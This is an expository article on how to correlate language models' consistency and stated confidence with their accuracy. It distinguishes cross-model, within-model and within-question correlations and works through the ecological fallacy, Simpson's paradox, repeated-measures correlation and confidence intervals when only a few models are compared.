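# Correlating a language model's consistency and confidence with its accuracy: across models, within one model, and for a single response

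## What is being correlated, and at which level

Researchers usually evaluate a language model by asking it questions and comparing its replies with an answer key. When they have no key, they often use a black-box measure, which is a number computed from the model's outputs alone. Most such measures record either how consistently the model answers when asked again or how confident it claims to be.

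Evaluators hope to estimate accuracy from consistency or confidence on questions without an answer key, because one or the other rose with accuracy on questions that have a key. That correlation may mean that more consistent models are more accurate. It may also mean that a single model is right more often on the questions it answers consistently, or that among several replies to one question, those with higher consistency or confidence scores are better. One of these can be true where another is false.

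### Why evaluators do without a key

In finance, proprietary data and compliance rules often prevent firms from sharing the correct answers, as Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) point out in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. In medicine, someone with clinical training has to write the answer key, which is expensive. *CancerGUIDE* (2025), which tests models on cancer treatment guidelines, tries six substitutes for a benchmark with human labels. Some of them treat the answers a model gives consistently as correct.

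An evaluator can check a model's forecasts for consistency right away, but can't score their accuracy until the outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) put together 3,000 consistency checks on events that resolve in 2028.

### The measures

Consistency is how much a model's answers agree when an evaluator repeats a question, rewords it, or asks a logically related one.

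The simplest way to test consistency is to repeat a question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) put each question to a model under five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices) and computed the share of matching pairs among the answers, which they call the consistency rate. Suppose a model, asked five times for the capital of Australia, replies Canberra four times and Sydney once. Six of the ten possible pairs match, so the consistency rate is .6. The share of the most frequent answer is .8, and a measure that counts only unanimous agreement gives zero. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Llama-3.1 405B had a consistency rate of 83.3% but gave the same answer under all five seeds for only 73.4% of the questions. A consistency figure is therefore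 hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

Multiple-choice answers can be compared directly, but comparing free-text replies requires judging whether different wordings mean the same thing. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, had 2,976 people rate the similarity of such replies and found that the usual automatic scores agreed poorly with the human ratings. Some apparent inconsistency in free text may therefore come from the tool that compares the replies.

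An evaluator can also reword a question without changing its meaning, for example by asking "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" instead of "What is the boiling point of water at sea level?" In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) generated five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models on all six versions. They always took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, so any change of answer came from the wording and not from chance. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions for 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Other researchers reorder the answer options, translate the question or add irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues use ten kinds of variation, one of which repeats the question with differently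 worded instructions for the reasoning.

Logical consistency involves questions that differ in meaning but constrain each other's answers. If a model gives a probability of .5 to Trump being elected US president and .7 to someone else being elected, the probabilities add up to 1.2, so at least one must be wrong regardless of who wins. Conditional probabilities allow a similar check. A model that gives .5 to rain tomorrow and .4 to a match being cancelled if it rains should give .2 to both rain and a cancellation. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For probabilities of .5 and .6 on an event and its opposite, the profit is about .01 on their scale, and they count a check as failed when the profit is at least that large.

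Stated confidence is the probability or score that a model gives when asked how sure it is. For example, a model answers "Lima" when asked for the capital of Peru, then answers 95 when asked how certain it is on a scale from 0 to 100. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, used this two-step procedure, in which the model writes out its reasoning and answer and then rates them. They also tried scores derived from the probabilities a model assigns to the pieces of text it produces. Such scores are often called confidence or certainty too, but they are not black-box measures, because they require access to the model's internals, or at least a provider that shares the probabilities.

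### Accuracy and its reference

The other quantity in the correlation is reference-based accuracy, the share of a model's answers that match an answer key or another trusted reference. The reference can itself be wrong. Paleka and colleagues generated some of their forecasting questions from news articles and used an automated web search to determine the outcomes; in their own tests, at most just under 5% of the resulting labels were wrong. *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives* (2025), which has models classify reports of road accidents, found slightly higher agreement among the models alone than when the official labels were included. The paper takes this as a sign that the models may have been right in places where the label was wrong, but models that share a mistake would produce the same pattern. Only rechecking the disputed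 reports could show which explanation is correct. Random errors in the key cause some correct answers to be marked wrong and some wrong answers to be marked correct, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes that a perfectly accurate model is necessarily perfectly consistent, at least where each question has one right answer. But a model can also be consistent by repeating a wrong answer, so Wu and colleagues treat consistency as a separate property that might predict accuracy but is not a form of it.

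### A grid of models, questions and responses

The data can be arranged in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each question. Each cell contains several responses, because the evaluator has asked that model that question several times. Each response is either correct (1) or wrong (0) and has a score on the black-box measure.

If an evaluator averages each row, every model has one average score on the measure and one accuracy. The cross-model correlation is the correlation between these two values, with one point per model. It is relevant to a buyer who can measure the consistency of two models but not their accuracy, and who must decide whether to choose the more consistent one.

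The within-model correlation measures how consistency or confidence relates to correctness across one model's answers to many questions. It is useful to someone who has already chosen a model and needs to decide which of its answers to check, such as a reviewer who has time to check only a hundred of a thousand answers by hand.

The within-question correlation compares several responses from one model to the same question. It matters when a user wants to keep the best of them. Instead of taking the most frequent answer, Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted each response's vote by the model's confidence in it. When the model stated its confidence on a 0–100 scale, ten weighted responses did as well as about 14 unweighted ones, on average over nine models and four datasets. This gain requires confidence to differ between right and wrong responses to the same question, so a model that is merely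 more confident on easy questions would not produce it.

Researchers who test automatic scores for translations and summaries have long made similar distinctions under other names. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) arrange their data by systems and inputs. Their system level is the cross-model correlation, and their item level is the within-model correlation, averaged over the systems. Their input level, which compares different systems' outputs for one input, is easy to mistake for the within-question correlation, which compares several responses by the same model. They also describe a global level, which pools all scores from all systems. For language models, this gives the pooled correlation, which mixes differences between models with differences between answers. On the summarization data they examined first, any two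 ways of computing the correlation ranked the automatic scores differently, and the rankings diverged more when the two ways grouped the data differently.

Not every measure has a value at every level. A consistency rate describes a whole cell. All five replies about the capital of Australia share the same .6, so the rate cannot help anyone choose between Canberra and Sydney. To compare responses within a cell, an evaluator needs a score for each response. One such score is the share of the other responses that give the same answer, which is three out of four for each Canberra response and zero for the Sydney response. Wu and colleagues define a score for each response and a score for the prompt, which is the average of its responses' scores. Stated confidence already comes with each response. Logical consistency describes a pair or larger set of questions, so it is easy to average over a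 model but hard to attach to one answer.

The stack in each cell also has to contain more than one response. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variation in one model's scores as follows:

total variance = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance among responses to the same question

With a single response per question, an evaluator sees only the total variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks scored by a language model, and uses three runs for that reason. The variation within cells is also substantial. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, the noise from generating new answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

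### Pearson, Spearman and AUROC

Pearson's correlation coefficient, written *r*, expresses how closely the points in a scatter plot follow a straight line. For pairs of values *x* and *y* with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A product in the numerator is positive when both values are above their means or both are below, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The denominator scales *r* to run from −1 (a falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a rising line). One or two unusual points can change *r* a lot, and *r* stays below 1 if the relation always rises but bends. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical paper on a similar problem, gives an example in which *y* always increases with *x* but *r* is .78.

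Spearman's coefficient can handle a curved relationship like this because it replaces each value with its rank (lowest, second lowest and so on) and then computes Pearson's coefficient on the ranks. In the example just mentioned, it would be 1. However, it ignores the size of the gaps between values, so it treats two models next to each other in the accuracy ranking the same way whether their accuracies are nearly equal or far apart.

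Across models, both quantities are averages, and either coefficient will do. A single answer, however, is either right or wrong. One can still compute Pearson's *r* with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and it will be positive if the correct answers have the higher average score, but its size also depends on the share of answers that are correct. Many researchers prefer the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher on the measure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

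If a model gives three correct answers with stated confidences of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong ones with 70 and 60, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in four pairs and the lower in one, and the remaining pair is tied. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 4.5/6, or .75. A measure unrelated to correctness gets .5 and a perfect one gets 1. Below .5, wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that states 99 whenever it is right and 98 whenever it is wrong has an AUROC of 1, even though every answer it gives 98 is wrong.

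*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares responses to the same question by computing an AUROC for each question and averaging the results. This leaves out questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because AUROC needs both a correct and an incorrect response to compare.

### Six invented models

The following table uses invented data. Six models, A to F, each answer the same questions several times. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and agreement is the share of questions on which its repeated answers agree.

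| Model | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | .40 | .55 |
| B | .50 | .45 |
| C | .60 | .70 |
| D | .70 | .60 |
| E | .80 | .80 |
| F | .90 | .85 |

All six models answer the same questions, which simplifies the comparison. If B had been tested on easier questions than A, its higher accuracy might be due to the questions. Each row of the table supplies one point for a cross-model correlation. The table has no data on individual answers, so it can't show whether model C, for example, is right more often on the 70% of questions where its answers agree than on the other 30%.

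## Separating differences between models from differences within a model

The six-model table gives a cross-model correlation of .86. Even if six models were enough to trust that figure, it would not determine the within-model correlations, because the covariance across all the answers is the sum of a between-model part and a within-model part, which can differ in size and sign.

### How the covariance splits

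Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives Pearson's *r*. Suppose that every model answers the same number of questions. Let xᵢⱼ be the score of model *i*'s answer to question *j* on the black-box measure, x̄ᵢ the average score of model *i*, and x̄ the average over all answers of all models. An answer's deviation from the overall average is then the sum of its deviation from its own model's average and that model's deviation from the overall average:

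xᵢⱼ − x̄ = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ) + (x̄ᵢ − x̄)

Correctness, yᵢⱼ, splits in the same way. Multiplying the two sums gives four products. Two of them combine a deviation within a model with a deviation between models, and these average to zero, because the deviations from a model's own average add up to zero. This leaves

total covariance = average covariance within models + covariance of the model means

If some models have answered more questions than others, each model counts in proportion to its number of answers.

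In the six-model table, *x* is 1 if a model's repeated answers to a question agree and 0 if they don't. The covariance of the model means is .0204. The covariance within a model is the correlation within that model times the standard deviations of agreement and correctness. The standard deviation of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 with average *p* is √(p(1 − p)). If the within-model correlation is .15 in every model, the covariance within models averages .0302 and the total covariance is .0506. Over all answers, the standard deviations are .474 for agreement and .477 for correctness, so the pooled correlation is .0506/(.474 × .477), or .22.

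The next table repeats the calculation for two other within-model correlations and shows what each would mean for model C if it had answered 1,000 questions.

| Within-model correlation in every model | C's correct answers where its repeated answers agree (700 questions) | C's correct answers where they disagree (300 questions) | Pooled correlation, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| .15 | 454 (65%) | 146 (49%) | .22 |
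| 0 | 420 (60%) | 180 (60%) | .09 |
| −.15 | 386 (55%) | 214 (71%) | −.04 |

In every row, C answers 600 questions correctly and agrees with itself on 700. Its averages are always .60 and .70, the other models' averages don't change either, and the cross-model correlation stays at .86. But a reviewer with limited time should start with C's inconsistent answers if the correlation is .15 and with its consistent ones if it is −.15. C's averages are compatible with any within-model correlation from −.53 to .80. (In model F, which gives few wrong answers, the lowest possible value is −.14. Using that for F still gives a pooled correlation of −.04.)

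Dividing the identity by the overall standard deviations shows how much each level contributes to the pooled correlation:

pooled *r* = ηₓηᵧ × cross-model *r* + √(1 − ηₓ²) √(1 − ηᵧ²) × within-model *r*

Here ηₓ² is the share of the variance in the measure that lies between models, and ηᵧ² is the same share for correctness. In the six-model table the shares are 8.7% and 12.8%, so the cross-model correlation has a weight of .105 and the within-model correlation has a weight of .892. Single answers vary much more than model averages do, so the pooled correlation stays close to the within-model one even though the cross-model correlation is .86.

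Stated confidence can behave differently, because some models state nearly the same confidence for everything. If 90% of the variance in confidence lay between models and accuracy were as in the six-model table, the between-model and within-model correlations would have weights of .34 and .30. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models matched three short texts to the ages and genders of their writers. DeepSeek V4 stated an average confidence of 88% and was right 23% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 stated 67% and was right 94% of the time. Across the six models, average confidence and accuracy correlate at about −.5. In such data, the pooled correlation could be negative just because the more confident models tend to be less accurate, even if every model were more confident when it was right.

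### Robinson's census figures

Sociologists had this problem long before language models existed. They often had statistics about areas but not about the people living there, so they used correlations across areas to draw conclusions about people. Robinson tested this practice in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census, which let him compute correlations across both areas and individuals.

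| Correlation between | Individuals | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | .203 | .773 | .946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | .118 | −.526 | −.619 |

The figures for individuals cover the whole population aged ten and over, so they correspond to a pooled correlation over all models' answers. The figures for states and regions correspond to a cross-model correlation.

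Foreign-born people were more often illiterate than native-born people, yet states with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. In 2011, Manfred te Grotenhuis and two colleagues found that Robinson had used the wrong data for the states. They corrected the correlation across states from −.526 to −.46, which is still opposite in sign to the correlation across individuals.

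Robinson explained the gap by solving the equation above for the correlation between areas. He also pointed out that an area's percentages determine only the totals in its table of people, and that many different tables have the same totals, as the three versions of model C do. He concluded that correlations between areas can't substitute for correlations between individuals.

Merging the states into nine regions made both correlations stronger, although no one's literacy had changed. Averaging all of a developer's models into one point could likewise strengthen a correlation across models, so that correlation depends partly on what the evaluator counts as one model.

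The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relation between groups also holds for their members. An evaluator commits it by trusting a model's consistent answers because more consistent models are more accurate. The blog post *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) quotes the statisticians Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who trace the name to a 1958 paper by Selvin and the idea to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike.

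### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a relation in the combined data reverses, or in looser usage disappears, within every group. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructs an example to test language models on. Across all the invented students, longer study goes with better grades (*r* = .63), but within each subgroup it goes with worse grades (*r* of about −.96).

The six-model table can also produce such a reversal. If the within-model correlation is −.05 in every model, the pooled correlation is .05. If it is −.15 in every model, the pooled correlation is also negative, and only the cross-model correlation is positive. An evaluator who compared only the pooled and within-model correlations would miss this second reversal.

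The ecological fallacy can occur without a reversal of sign. Anyone who took Robinson's .773 for the correlation between individuals would greatly overestimate it, but would get the sign right. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a comment on a study that used county averages, gives an invented example in which the correlation is .998 between group averages and −.07 between individuals. With only 16 individuals, the −.07 is indistinguishable from zero.

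Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, found a similar gap in language models, with languages as the groups. They changed a model's written reasoning, for example by replacing one word with its opposite, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. They then correlated this drop with the model's confidence, taken from its internal probabilities. Between languages, the correlation was −.97, meaning that models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident. Within languages, it was −.01. Both can hold because a language's average drop can rise when more of its answers depend on the reasoning, whether or not those are the less confident answers. A one-word mistake affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba.

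The correlation across models can also depend on which models are grouped together. Lunardi and colleagues reworded benchmark questions and compared models' accuracy with their consistency. The correlation was −.51 among smaller models and .79 among larger ones, so a single correlation for all the models would have hidden this difference. Because each data point was one model on one dataset, both correlations also mix differences between models with differences between datasets. Splitting the covariance by dataset would separate the two.

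### The converse error

A strong within-model correlation doesn't show that more consistent models are more accurate. Suppose the agreement figures in the six-model table were reversed, so that A, the least accurate model, had .85 and F, the most accurate, had .55. The cross-model correlation would then be −.86. Every model could still have a within-model correlation of .30, and the pooled correlation would be .17. This could happen if the weaker models generated text with less randomness. They would repeat themselves more on all questions, but each model's answers would still vary most on the questions that were hardest for it. A buyer who chose the most consistent model because of the within-model correlations would get the least accurate one.

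Epidemiologists call this the individualistic fallacy. According to *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, decades of warnings about Robinson's problem have led many epidemiologists to believe that associations between individuals are inherently closer to the truth. Idrovo (2011), in *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy*, reports the view that recognizing the individualistic fallacy is as important as recognizing the ecological fallacy.

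### Start with one correlation per model

An evaluator with data on single answers should first compute the correlation, or the AUROC, separately for each model. This doesn't require assuming that the models are alike. If the data come from several datasets, the evaluator should also compute it separately for each dataset, because a model may be more confident and more accurate on an easy dataset than on a hard one, even if its confidence within each dataset is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

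*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines four models separately on two datasets. When the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, the AUROC ranged from .51 to .68. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence of 100. With so little variation, a correlation would not be very informative, and if all the scores had been equal, *r* would be undefined. A report should describe such a case as "no variation in the measure" rather than as a correlation of zero.

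For each model, the evaluator should report the number of questions, the accuracy, the spread of the measure and a confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data). A large number of answers can be misleading if they concern only a few texts. Lee scored more than 3,000 answers and found a positive correlation (.12) between stated confidence and correctness in only one of the six models, but all the answers concerned the same three texts. More repetitions make the figures for those texts more precise but don't show whether they hold for other texts.

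### Combine the models without mixing the levels

If the correlations within each model are similar, one number can summarize them. The evaluator subtracts each model's average score from its scores and its average correctness from its correctness values, then pools the results from all models and computes one correlation. This removes the covariance due to differences between model averages and keeps the covariance within models. Adding 20 points to one model's stated confidence on every question, for example, wouldn't change the result.

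Repeated measures correlation, which Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, present as a method for studies that test the same people several times, gives the same coefficient. It fits parallel lines to the data, one for each person or model, with a common slope but different heights. The coefficient is

r_rm = ±√[SS_measure / (SS_measure + SS_error)]

where SS_measure is the variation within models that the common slope explains, SS_error is the variation within models that it leaves unexplained, and the sign is that of the slope. (The paper's original equations for the lines contained errors, which Bakdash and Marusich (2019), in *Corrigendum*, correct.)

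The method differs from simple centring in its degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information used in the significance test. With *N* models and *k* answers from each, there are N(k − 1) − 1, because estimating each model's average uses up one. For six models and 1,000 questions this is 5,993, compared with 5,998 if one ignores the averages. The difference is much larger when each group has few observations. In one of Bakdash and Marusich's examples, with two brain scans from each of 72 people, the correct number is 71, but ignoring the averages gives 142.

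In another of their examples, 11 people searched for objects on a screen in four blocks of trials each. The correlation between response time and accuracy was −.41 within people and .59 between them, though the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Pooling all 44 blocks gave a correlation of .38 with a *p*-value of .01, but this looks statistically significant only because the calculation treats the 44 blocks as if they came from 44 different people.

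Repeated measures correlation assumes a straight-line relation and errors that are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Answers scored as right or wrong don't meet these assumptions about errors, so the coefficient is better used to describe the data than to test a hypothesis. The method also assumes that one slope fairly summarizes all the models. If three models had correlations of .30 and three had −.30, the combined correlation would be near zero and describe none of them. It should therefore appear next to each model's own correlation, with a plot of each model's data.

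Unlike the participants in most studies of people, the language models all answer the same questions. A badly worded question may make several models fail at once, so 6,000 answers provide fewer than 6,000 independent pieces of evidence. Bakdash and Marusich's software can estimate the correlation's uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the observations at random many times and recomputing the correlation each time. But it redraws each person's observations separately. For language models, it is better to redraw whole questions, keeping all six models' answers to each question together. The resulting interval applies to these six models on similar questions.

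AUROCs can be averaged over models, with each model weighted equally. A pooled AUROC has the same problem as a pooled correlation, because it compares correct answers from one model with wrong answers from another. If agreement were unrelated to correctness within each of the six models, each model would have an AUROC of .50, but the pooled value would be .54.

### Estimate both levels in one regression

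A logistic regression can estimate the two relations together and is suited to answers that are either right or wrong. It predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

log-odds = a + b_between × x̄ᵢ + b_within × (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ) + uᵢ + vⱼ

The regression includes the model's average score and the answer's deviation from that average as separate predictors. If it included only the raw score xᵢⱼ, a single coefficient would mix the between-model and within-model relationships, as the pooled correlation does.

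When model C has a within-model correlation of .15, its answers agree in 700 cases, of which 454 are right and 246 wrong. They disagree in 300 cases, of which 146 are right and 154 wrong. The odds of being right are about 1.95 times as high when the answers agree. If C were the only model and there were no adjustment for questions, b_within would be the natural logarithm of this ratio, or .67.

The terms uᵢ and vⱼ are random effects, adjustments for each model and each question that the analysis assumes come from normal distributions around zero. All the models answer the same questions, and the question effects account for some questions being harder for all of them. The model effects allow two equally consistent models to differ in accuracy. Without them, the analysis would treat thousands of answers as independent evidence about b_between, even though they come from only six models. Resck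 and colleagues make the same point about their comparison between languages, which includes only eight languages, however many answers the models generate in each.

The regression assumes that the log-odds change linearly and that b_within is the same for every model. An evaluator can let b_within vary by model, but Bakdash and Marusich note that random effects typically need at least five groups, and six models is barely more than that. The regression also assumes that the random effects are unrelated to the predictors. This fails if models answer easy questions more consistently, in which case the question effects don't fully remove the influence of difficulty. b_within also doesn't measure exactly the same thing as the plain within-model correlation. Consistent answers may be right more often partly because they are answers to easier questions, and the question effects remove some of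 that influence.

The report should contain both coefficients with their confidence intervals, the difference between them, the spread of the random effects, and the numbers of models, questions and answers. If the two coefficients clearly differ, a single figure for the relation between consistency and accuracy would be misleading. If b_between has a very wide interval, we can't tell from the data whether they differ.

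Analysing the data in more than one way also helps. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares how models describe themselves with how people rate their behaviour. Each of the 25 models answered the questionnaire 30 times, but the correlations between models use one point per model. Wordiness was the only trait on which self-descriptions and ratings seemed to match, with a correlation of .40 and an interval from −.18 to .70. Contreras then analysed the 906 individual ratings by several methods. The relation was significant when the calculation allowed for similarity among ratings in the same group, but not in a regression with random effects. Reporting only the significant result would overstate the evidence that self-descriptions and ratings match on wordiness.

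## Judging a correlation that rests on few models

The sample size of a cross-model correlation is the number of models, however many questions each answered. If each of the six models in the table had answered a million questions, their averages would be more exact, but the scatter plot would still have six points, and a seventh model could fall far from the others. The correlation of .86 deserves about as much trust as a correlation between height and weight in six people, however precisely they were measured.

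### Fisher's interval

A 95% confidence interval shows how much a correlation could vary because of which models happened to be in the sample. For a high *r*, it can't be symmetrical, because *r* has more room to fall than to rise. Ronald Fisher's method therefore converts *r* to a scale without limits:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

On this scale, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) depends only on the number of models, *n*:

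SE = 1/√(n − 3)

In the six-model table, *r* is .856 before rounding, so *z* is 1.277. The standard error is 1/√3, or .577. Going 1.96 standard errors down and up from 1.277 gives .146 and 2.409. The last step converts these two values back:

r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1)

The interval runs from about .15 to .98, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no relation between agreement and accuracy to a nearly perfect one. An observed correlation of .90 would have an interval of about .09 to .99 with five models, .62 to .98 with ten, and .80 to .95 with 30.

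With so few models, even these limits are rough. The method assumes that the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, which can't be exactly true of percentages. Six points are too few to check this assumption. The formula for the standard error is an approximation that improves as *n* grows. With three models, it divides by zero, so there is no interval. Fisher's *z* also tends to be too high by about r/[2(n − 1)]. Subtracting this from the six-model value moves the lower limit from .15 to .06.

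### The exact rank test

A test based on ranks doesn't assume a normal distribution. If agreement were unrelated to accuracy, every order of the models by agreement would be equally likely. Four models can be put in 24 orders, one of which matches the accuracy ranking and one of which reverses it. The two-sided *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme, in either direction, when there is no relation. Even a perfect match therefore has a *p*-value of 2/24, or .083, so with four models this test can't give a *p*-value below the usual limit of .05. With five models there are 120 orders, and the lowest possible *p*-value is 2/120, or .017.

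The two-sided test is safer because more consistent models can also be less accurate. An evaluator who predicted a positive correlation before seeing the data could use a one-sided test, which would give a p-value of .042 for four models.

From lowest to highest agreement, the six models in the table are B, A, D, C, E and F. This is the accuracy order with two pairs of neighbours swapped. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, Spearman's coefficient is

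ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 24/210 = .89

Of the 720 possible orders, 12 give a coefficient at least this high and 12 give one at least as far below zero, so *p* is 24/720, or .033. This is some evidence that a relation exists, but *p* doesn't measure how strong the relation is.

### Models from the same family

Both methods assume that each model is an independent piece of evidence. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may resemble each other in both consistency and accuracy.

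Suppose A and B come from one developer, C and D from a second, and E and F from a third. The correlation between the three developers' averages is .999, higher than the .86 for single models, but with three points the lowest possible *p*-value is .33. Among each of the first two developers' models, the more accurate one has the lower agreement. So the .86 could come entirely from differences between developers, in which case it wouldn't help someone choose between two models by the same developer.

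Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, faced this problem with real models. They measured how often a model changed its answer when given counterarguments, and then had three copies of the model debate multiple-choice questions. They tested whether models that changed their answers more easily also lost more correct majorities during the debate. Six of their 14 models belonged to the Qwen family, so they averaged the models within each family and correlated the seven family means. Spearman's coefficient was .89, with an exact *p*-value of .012. The coefficient for the 14 separate models was .86, but treating them as independent would have made the *p*-value far too small.

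Averaging by family also hides differences between models. Among the Qwen models, the share of correct majorities that debate turned wrong ranged from 5% to 48%. Seven points are also too few to separate competing explanations. Accuracy before the debate predicted the losses almost as well as the counterargument test did (−.82), and when Li and colleagues adjusted for this accuracy, the test's correlation with the losses fell to .77, with a *p*-value of .088.

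Linguists have the same difficulty, because related languages inherited many features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) keeps every language in a regression that gives each one a component shared with its family and a component of its own. In one example, it finds a positive correlation across families between the type of affix a language uses and the type of adposition (a word such as "in" or "under"), but it can't determine whether the correlation also holds within families. An evaluator could use such a regression for language models, but would need many families, and several models in most of them, to estimate both components.

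### Prompts and reasoning modes are not models

An evaluator can increase the number of points by running each model with several prompts or at several levels of reasoning effort. If each of the six models gave the same averages under three prompts, the plot would have 18 points and *r* would still be .86. Fisher's formula with *n* = 18 would narrow the interval from .15–.98 to .65–.95, even though no new model had been tested. In a follow-up on reasoning models, Li and colleagues list gpt-oss-20b twice among 11 rows, at low and at medium effort. The two rows help show what reasoning effort does, but they shouldn't count as two models in a correlation. The evaluator can average a model's rows or choose one setting for all models beforehand.

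Counting pairs of models inflates the sample size even faster. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compares 20 variants of one model, which form 190 pairs. Each variant appears in 19 of the pairs, so the paper doesn't treat the pairs as independent. Instead, it leaves out one variant at a time and uses a test that shuffles the labels of whole variants.

### Correlated errors on questions are a different problem

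Many studies have found that language models get the same questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of questions with four answer options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. *Hidden Clones* (2026) correlated the right and wrong answers of 17 models that process images and text. The average correlation was .67 between models of the same family and .53 between models of different families.

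These findings matter to anyone who lets several models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the average correlation between models' errors, φ̄, into an effective number of votes from *k* models:

k/[1 + (k − 1)φ̄]

For nine models with an average correlation of .391, this gives 2.18 votes. It would be wrong to use 2.18 as the sample size of a cross-model correlation, and Fisher's formula would then require the square root of a negative number. If one model gets half the questions right, and another gets 90% right and fails only on questions the first also fails, the two are partly redundant as voters. But they are still two widely separated points in the correlation, and both can be informative.

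What matters for the correlation is whether models depart from the general relation in the same way. Two models from one developer might both be unusually consistent for their accuracy because the developer runs them with little randomness. They would lie on the same side of the line through the points even if they never missed the same question. A standard approximation describes the effect when every family has *m* models. The variance of the line's estimated slope grows by a factor of

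1 + (m − 1)ρₓρₑ

Here ρₓ is the correlation between family members' scores on the measure, and ρₑ is the correlation between their distances from the line. With two models per family and both correlations at .7, the factor is 1.49, so six models provide about as much information as four unrelated ones. Three pairs of models are far too few to estimate either correlation.

### One extreme model

Removing model F from the six-model table lowers the correlation from .86 to .76, and Fisher's interval then runs from −.37 to .98. A single model can have a much larger effect. In a preliminary study discussed below, one outlier halves the correlation.

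An extreme model can also create a correlation. Suppose five models have accuracies of .78, .79, .80, .81 and .82 and agreements of .80, .76, .78, .79 and .75. The Pearson correlation between accuracy and agreement is −.53. Adding a very weak model with an accuracy of .30 and an agreement of .40 raises it to .99, but the six points show only that the weak model has lower accuracy and agreement than the others. Spearman's coefficient is less sensitive to such a point and rises from −.60 to .09. A large gap between the two coefficients is a good reason to look at the plot.

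### The range of models

Even without an outlier, the size of *r* depends on how different the models are. Suppose the line and the scatter around it stay the same, but the spread of the accuracies is multiplied by *k*. The new correlation is

r′ = kr/√(1 − r² + k²r²)

If the six accuracies ran from .525 to .775 instead of from .40 to .90, *k* would be one half and the expected correlation would be .64 instead of .86. The relation between agreement and accuracy would be the same, but the scatter would be larger relative to the differences between models.

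*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) shows this effect with published scores of more than 200 models, testing whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. Models next to each other in the ranking gave lower correlations than models chosen at random, and the difference grew as the number of models fell. Because two benchmarks can agree well across a wide range of models but poorly on the best few, the paper recommends reporting correlations for several ranges. The same applies to consistency and accuracy. A buyer choosing among the best five models needs the correlation among models of that quality, and a figure that includes much weaker models will probably be too high.

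### The best of many measures

An evaluator might try ten black-box measures and report the one that correlates best with accuracy. If none of them has anything to do with accuracy and they are independent of one another, each still has a 5% chance of a *p*-value below .05. The chance that at least one of the ten gets there is 1 − .95¹⁰, or 40%. With six models, a Pearson correlation needs to be at least .81 in size to reach that level, so the winner will look impressive. (The exact rank test is slightly stricter. With six models, its highest possible value below .05 is .033, which makes the chance 29%.)

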